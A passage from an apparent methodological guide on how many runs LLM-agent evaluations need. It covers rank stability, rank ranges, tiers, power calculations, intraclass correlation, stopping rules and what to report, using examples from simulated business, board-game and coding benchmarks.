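Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by less than 0.004, and swapping seven separate pairs of neighbours would still leave it at 0.975. A correlation of 0.898 corresponds to a typical change of about two places per model.

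The top three are stable as a group because Fable 5, in third place, is $38,000 ahead of the next model. Their order is much less certain. Pan and colleagues recorded how often both halves had the same leader but did not report the figure. Their means and standard deviations suggest that the leaders matched slightly under half the time. Lower down, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by $880, but the standard error of that difference is about $15,000.

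The correlation can be this high because the means span a ninefold range. If the true means were ten times closer together and the runs varied just as much, noise would determine most of the ranking. The correlation therefore depends on which models the researchers included, and adding a few very weak ones would raise it without making comparisons between similarly performing models more certain. The 50,000 splits also reuse the same 150 runs, all from one simulated market.

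### Smaller differences in board games

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, tested 12 agents, each a combination of model and scaffold, in ten strategy board games. They ran 480 three-player matches and scored each agent by the share of opponents it finished ahead of. The broad order was again fairly stable. A ranking from nine games put 83.9% of pairs of agents in the same order as the tenth game did.

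The exact rankings were less certain. The top two configurations, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 75.6% and 75.4%, and the interval for the difference was −8.6 to 9.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also compared rankings within a single game, using two halves of 24 matches each. In Splendor, the two rankings ordered only about 59% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A separate set of 72 matches tested whether changing the scaffold helps some models more than others. Two models played nine scenarios each of Splendor and 7 Wonders with each of two scaffolds, OpenCode and Qwen Code. Each scenario had a fixed seed, seat and pair of opponents. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 33.3% with OpenCode and 63.9% with Qwen Code, a gain of 30.6 points with an interval from 5.6 to 52.8. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 58.3% with both.

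The data don't settle whether Qwen Code helps the Qwen model more than the other model. The Qwen model's gain is 30.6 points, which is significant, and the other model's is zero. The difference between the gains is therefore also 30.6 points, but its interval runs from −5.6 to 69.4. The difference is less certain than the Qwen model's gain alone because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two.

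Measuring each model's gain separately in each game gives four comparisons. Only Qwen3.8-Flash's gain in 7 Wonders, 44.4 points, had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero (11.1 to 77.8). To correct for the four comparisons, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the intervals at the 98.75% level. The interval for Qwen3.8-Flash in 7 Wonders widened to 0.0 to 83.3, so all four included zero.

In a further 48 matches, Qwen3.8-Max did better with Qwen Code in all six of its paired Splendor scenarios, by an average of 58.3 points. The sign test gives p = 0.031, but correcting for four comparisons raises this to 0.125. With that correction, even an advantage in every pair would need at least eight pairs to be significant. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment, not as proof of a general pattern.

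### Rank ranges and tiers

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives each model a range of possible ranks rather than an exact rank, which the data may not support. The ranges are based on tests of every pair of models, corrected for multiple comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

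For the three shops, only C's lead over B is still significant after the correction. C could therefore rank 1st or 2nd, B 2nd or 3rd, and A anywhere from 1st to 3rd. A has the lowest median but could still be the best, because its runs vary so much.

In Business Arena, Welch's t-test gave p below 0.05 for 74 of the 105 pairs. Of these, 35 remain significant after the Bonferroni correction and 36 after Holm's. The Bonferroni results give the following ranges.

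| Models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 | 1 to 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 14 |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 | 2 to 14 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1 to 15 |
| GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Max, MiniMax M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 to 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9 to 15 |

Fable 5 came third but has the narrowest range among the top models, because its runs vary less than those of the two models above it. The ranges are wide partly because all 15 ranges must be correct at once in 95% of studies. Someone who had decided beforehand to ask only about Gemini 3.1 Pro would need to correct for just 14 comparisons, which would narrow its range to 1 to 6.

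The analyst can also bootstrap the whole ranking. In each repetition, the analyst resamples every configuration's runs and ranks the results, then counts how often each configuration takes each place across all repetitions. Agarwal and colleagues plot these frequencies for learning algorithms. The frequencies for the medians of the three shops are as follows.

| Configuration | First | Second | Third |
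|---|---|---|---|
| C | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0.02% |
| B | 0.3% | 90.3% | 9.4% |
| A | 5.8% | 3.6% | 90.6% |

These percentages show how often each rank occurs across resamples, not the probability that the rank is correct. B finishes above A in about 91% of resamples, yet the rank test for the same runs gives p = 0.31. The bootstrap treats the observed gap between B and A as the true gap, so it makes the order look more certain than it is. Xu and colleagues also rank models in their smaller draws. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two models came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third in 26.4%.

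*Tiers* are simpler to read but discard more information. Xu and colleagues go down the ranking and keep adding models to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. With 80% ranges, this puts 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. The same rule would put the first 14 models in the Business Arena table in one tier, because ranks 6 and 7 are possible for all of them, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly better than GLM 5.2 in that market. Models in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, so a study that reports tiers should also list the pairs it could separate.

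With enough data, most pairs of models can be told apart. Plomecka and colleagues separated 693 of 741 pairs using 147,015 matches, though many neighbours in the middle of their table still overlap. To avoid counting trivial differences, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and calling one model better only if the data show that its lead is larger than that.

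## Choosing the number of runs and reporting the result

A researcher can estimate how many runs a comparison needs before launching any of them. For two means, the standard planning formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

Here n is the number of runs of each configuration, SD is the standard deviation of single runs, and the difference is the smallest true gap between the means that the researcher wants to detect. The 2 appears because both means have an error and the variances of those errors add. The 1.96 is how many standard errors the observed gap must reach to be significant at the 5% level.

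The 0.84 sets the study's *power*, the chance that it detects a real difference of the chosen size. If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall below the 1.96 cutoff half the time, so the power would be 50%. If the true gap is 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), the observed gap falls below the cutoff only 20% of the time, which gives the conventional power of 80%.

The constants multiply to about 15.7, so n is 15.7 times the square of SD/difference. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

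Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to work out how many times to run a coding agent on their 500 tasks. They calculated n for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations (in percentage points) among their twelve configurations.

| Gain to detect | SD 0.7 | SD 1.5 | SD 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median spread, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Raising the power to 95% would increase the number of runs for a 2-point gain to 15.

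The smallest entries in the table are too low because the formula assumes the standard deviation is known. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, and one run per agent gives no estimate. For a 5-point gain with a standard deviation of 1.5, the table gives two runs per agent, but a t-test would detect the gain only 45% of the time with two runs each, compared with 86% with three. Adding one run per agent to the formula's answer corrects most of this error.

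### What a simulated business needs

In Pan and colleagues' Business Arena results, the median standard deviation across the 15 models is $34,141. With that spread, the formula gives 46 runs per model to detect a true difference of $20,000, and 12 per model to detect $40,000. At CoffeeBench's average of $124 a run, running two models 46 times each would cost about $11,400.

The next table shows the smallest difference that a t-test can detect with 80% power when the spread has to be estimated. The last column gives the probability of superiority for a difference of that size, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

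| Runs per configuration | Smallest detectable difference in SDs | In Business Arena | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07 | $105,000 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.02 | $69,000 | 92% |
| 10 | 1.32 | $45,000 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.91 | $31,000 | 74% |
| 30 | 0.74 | $25,000 | 70% |

Three runs per model can therefore reliably detect a difference only if the better model wins nearly every time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), by contrast, ran each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on a single task and scored the results on a continuous scale. That many runs is enough to detect a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations.

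Low power also exaggerates the differences a study finds. With ten runs each and the middle spread, two models' means must differ by about $32,000 to be significant. If the true difference is $20,000, the study will detect it only about 24% of the time, and when it does, its estimate will be at least 60% too high.

When two configurations have different spreads, the analyst replaces 2 × SD² in the formula with the sum of the two variances. Confirming a $20,000 difference between Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, which were fairly consistent, would take 23 runs of each. Confirming the same difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results varied more, would take 131 of each. Opus 4.8's mean is only $880 above Opus 4.6's, and confirming a true difference that small would take nearly 24,000 runs of each. That many runs is impractical, so the plan should start from the smallest difference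 that would affect a decision.

Three changes to the analysis also change the number of runs:

- A comparison of medians needs about 1.57 times as many runs if scores are normal, which raises the 46 runs to 72 and the 12 to 18. With heavy tails, the median may need fewer runs than the mean.
- A correction for multiple comparisons replaces 1.96 with a larger number. For all 105 pairs of 15 models, the Bonferroni threshold corresponds to 3.49, and detecting $20,000 takes about 110 runs per model.
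- A paired comparison uses the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and drops the factor of 2.

*Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a simulation of agents who move about in families, planned a paired comparison on three measures, so it lowered the significance threshold to 0.05/3. It calculated that 16 matched setups would give 80% power to detect its weakest effect, which was 0.90 standard deviations of the paired differences. The paired formula gives 13, and the correction for estimating the spread from so few pairs adds three.

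### Where the standard deviation comes from

A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of the spread. Shop B's five balances have a standard deviation of 17.8. If B's balances are normally distributed, the 95% interval for its true standard deviation is 10.6 to 51, so detecting a difference of 20 between two shops with B's spread could take from about 5 to about 100 runs each. Published results for other models in the same simulator are usually a better guide, although some models' results vary much more than others'.

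The researcher should also give more runs to the shop whose results vary more. With the observed spreads, detecting a difference of 20 between shops A and B would take 58 runs of each, or 116 in total. Dividing the runs in proportion to the standard deviations is most efficient, and would give the same power with 93 runs, 69 of A and 24 of B.

Running more simulations sometimes barely improves the precision of a comparison. Tomašević and colleagues compared 30 simulations of an online forum with 30 periods from the real one. The simulations averaged 610 users (99% interval 595 to 625), and the real periods averaged 591 (505 to 677). Nearly all the uncertainty about the difference comes from the real forum, so doubling the number of simulations would narrow the interval for the difference by less than 1%.

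### Planning by simulation

The formula is a poor guide when runs either collapse or succeed, or when the planned analysis isn't a comparison of means. The researcher can then simulate the study itself on a computer, without running any agents:

1. Choose a plausible distribution of scores for each configuration, including its failure rate and the smallest difference worth detecting.
2. Draw n random scores from each distribution.
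3. Analyse these scores exactly as in the planned study, and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Change n until the power reaches the target.

The researcher should also repeat the exercise with two identical distributions to check that the analysis doesn't find false differences too often. Trying several plausible distributions can also help, because the answer depends on them.

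The choice of analysis can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose that two shops each go bankrupt in 40% of runs and then score zero. The first shop's surviving runs end between 95 and 105, and the second's end between 115 and 125. The true means differ by only 12, and bankruptcies make the spread so large that the formula requires about 320 runs of each shop. If the researcher instead plans to report the survival rates and use a rank test on the surviving runs, the power is 17% with five runs each, 83% with eight and 97% with ten. (This case is simple enough to calculate exactly.)

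Comparing survivors is reasonable here because the two shops survive equally often. If survival rates differ, the researcher needs enough runs to compare those too. Whether a single run survives has variance p(1 − p), where p is the survival rate, so detecting an increase from 50% to 80% takes about 36 runs of each configuration, and somewhat more with an exact test.

### Reliability across a set of models

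Some papers justify their number of runs with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from lasting differences between configurations:

intraclass correlation = between-configuration variance / (between-configuration variance + run-to-run variance)

It is also known as the *reliability* of a single run. If all the differences were due to luck, it would be 0, and if every configuration scored the same each time, it would be 1. Averaging k runs divides the run-to-run variance by k, so

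reliability of an average of k runs = between-configuration variance / (between-configuration variance + run-to-run variance / k)

In Business Arena, the reliability is 0.626 for one run, 0.893 for an average of five and 0.944 for an average of ten. Three runs per model would reach 0.8, a common target.

Wiedmann and colleagues made the same calculation for coding agents that operate specialist scientific models. They compared configurations within each task, using only completed runs.

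| Task | Reliability of one run | Runs needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying DNA sequences | 0.48 | 4.4 |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.46 | 4.8 |
| Estimating galaxies' redshifts | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| Answering astronomy questions | 0.29 | 9.6 |

Their paper recommends about five runs per configuration, based on pooling three of the tasks and counting only runs that made a genuine attempt. With all completed runs, the pooled figure is 6.2. Only 62% of the RNA runs finished, so a researcher would have to launch about eight to get 4.8 completed ones.

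If only genuine attempts count, the astronomy task needs 54 runs. The configurations are hard to tell apart because almost all the agents used the same weak specialist model and so scored nearly the same, not because the agents became noisier.

### Why reliable rankings can hide close models

Reliability depends on which configurations a study includes, as does the rank correlation between two halves of its runs. High reliability therefore doesn't mean that similar models can be told apart.

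In Business Arena, Kimi K3, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max rank sixth to ninth. If the study had included only these four models, with the same ten runs each, the estimated intraclass correlation would be zero, because their means are closer together than run-to-run noise alone would usually make them. The same is true of the top three models. The reliability of 0.944 for the full set comes mostly from the large gaps between groups of models.

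The reliability formula helps determine whether a study can roughly rank a varied set of models. The planning formula is the right one for choosing between two particular models. In Business Arena, three runs per model are enough for a reliability of 0.8, but detecting a $20,000 difference between two models takes 46 runs per model.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculated an intraclass correlation for each model across the questions in a test. A high value means that the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. Most models answered each question 64 times. The values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. These values don't show how many runs it takes to rank the models,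 because they describe differences between questions, not between models.

Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. This seems too strict, because the correlation falls when questions differ less in difficulty for a model, even if the model answers each question as consistently as before. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest correlation (0.496), compared with 64% and 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search. GPT-5's answers varied more from one attempt to the next, but most of the drop in correlation came from the smaller differences between questions.

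Using few runs can also make reliability look too high. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, the estimate was 0.428 with two attempts per question, 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the decline to regression to the mean. A more likely cause is that their formula doesn't subtract the part of the variance in question averages that comes from noise, which is largest when there are few attempts. That omission alone would give an estimate of about 0.35 with eight attempts, close to the reported 0.341. Pan and colleagues and Wiedmann and colleagues both subtract the noise.

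### How intervals narrow with more runs

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly intervals narrow in practice. It tested ten reasoning strategies and twelve models on six sets of tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing, with 30 runs of each combination. The table gives the median width of the 95% bootstrap intervals in percentage points.

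| Runs | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 5 | About 5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In theory, the width of a confidence interval is proportional to 1/√n, so going from 10 runs to 30 should divide it by about 1.7. The intervals for the models narrowed by that much, and those for the strategies narrowed by less. Most of the narrowing comes from the first ten runs, and each further run adds less.

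These intervals are for means, and bootstrap intervals for means are too narrow with only three runs, so the real improvement from 3 to 10 runs was larger than the table shows. Each run's score is also an average over 50 to 109 tasks. The interval for a single simulated business would start much wider and shrink at about the same rate.

A calculation in *ReasonBENCH* found that nine runs were enough to show that a configuration's standard deviation exceeds 2.1 points if it is really 4. The nine runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' table are for a different purpose. Detecting a 5-point difference between two configurations that each have a standard deviation of 4 points would take about 15 runs each, using *ReasonBENCH*'s target of 90% power.

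Doing 30 runs doesn't reduce the variation between individual runs. On one set of questions, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a study with one run of each would have ranked the two wrongly almost a quarter of the time.

### When to stop adding runs

Researchers should not keep adding runs until two intervals stop overlapping, because each extra check is another chance to find a difference produced by luck. With large samples of normally distributed scores, a team that tests two identical configurations at the 5% level after each of five equal batches has a 14% chance of finding a false difference. The chance rises to 19% with ten batches, and a team that keeps adding batches without limit will eventually find a false difference.

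Comparing medians from very few runs is riskier at the start, because the intervals of two identical configurations don't overlap in 10% of studies with three runs each. Adding a fourth or fifth run can't separate overlapping intervals, since each interval still covers the full range of its runs and can only widen. But from the sixth run on, the ends of a percentile interval move inwards from the extreme runs, so checking after every run becomes risky again.

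The simplest safe rule is to choose the number of runs in advance and stop at that number. If the result is inconclusive, the team can use those runs to plan a new study, then test only the new runs.

A team that wants to be able to stop early can schedule one intermediate check. For example, it could run each configuration five times and stop if a rank test gives p below 0.025. Otherwise, it runs each configuration five more times, tests all ten runs at the same threshold, and stops whatever the result. Each test has at most a 2.5% chance of a false positive, so the overall false positive rate stays within the usual 5% limit.

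With five runs per configuration, p is below 0.025 only if one configuration wins at least 24 of the 25 pairings. A team that had planned only to compare C with B would stop after five runs, because C won 24 pairings, but a team comparing C with A would continue, because C won only 20. When a study stops early, its estimate of the difference is usually too high, so the paper should report the stopping rule.

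A team may also use the first runs to estimate the spread and recalculate how many runs it needs. This does little harm if nobody looks at which configuration is ahead. A team that wants to check after every run can use *confidence sequences*, which are series of intervals that keep their stated coverage however often someone looks. They are wider than ordinary intervals, which is a serious drawback when runs are few.

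### What to report

A paper that compares a few runs of each configuration should include:

- every run's score, including bankruptcies and other failures
- the resampling unit, the number of units and the number of world seeds
- the rules for excluding runs, and every run excluded or restarted
- the method and level of each interval, and its true coverage if that differs
- the difference for each planned comparison, with an interval
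- the number of planned comparisons, and any added after seeing the scores
- everything held fixed, including the model version, prompt, scaffold, settings and simulator version

The individual scores are the most important thing to report, because a reader can use them to check nearly everything else. For example, EnterpriseArena reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro survived in 50% of five runs, which isn't a whole number of runs, and the individual scores would have explained the discrepancy.

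Tomašević and colleagues describe their intervals well, reporting 99% t-intervals for the main comparison and percentile bootstrap intervals for smaller checks. For the last item on the list, Mustahsan and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that records the benchmark and model versions, settings, number of trials, source of the seeds, scoring rules and known limitations.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents that test computer systems for security flaws, recommends reporting both a significance test and an effect size such as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. In a simulated business, the difference in dollars is usually more informative than Cohen's d, because a reader can compare it with what the better agent costs.

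The example report below on the three invented shops assumes that all the runs shared one world seed and that the researchers had planned all three comparisons.

Each configuration ran the same simulated shop five times with one world seed, and the analysis includes all fifteen runs. The final balances, in thousands of dollars, were 4, 41, 52, 60 and 143 for A; 48, 66, 71, 83 and 95 for B; and 88, 97, 104, 120 and 131 for C. The medians were 52, 71 and 104. With five runs, the range from lowest to highest is a 93.75% confidence interval for the median. Two runs of A, one of B and none of C ended below the opening balance of 50. C's median was 33 higher than B's, with a 95% percentile bootstrap interval of 5 to 65 from resampling runs. A rank test gave p = 0.0159, just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0167 for three planned comparisons. The comparisons of A with C (difference 52, interval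 −39 to 100, p = 0.15) and with B (difference 19, interval −72 to 67, p = 0.31) were inconclusive, mainly because A's results varied so much. These findings apply to one simulated market and to the model versions, prompts and scaffolds listed in the appendix.
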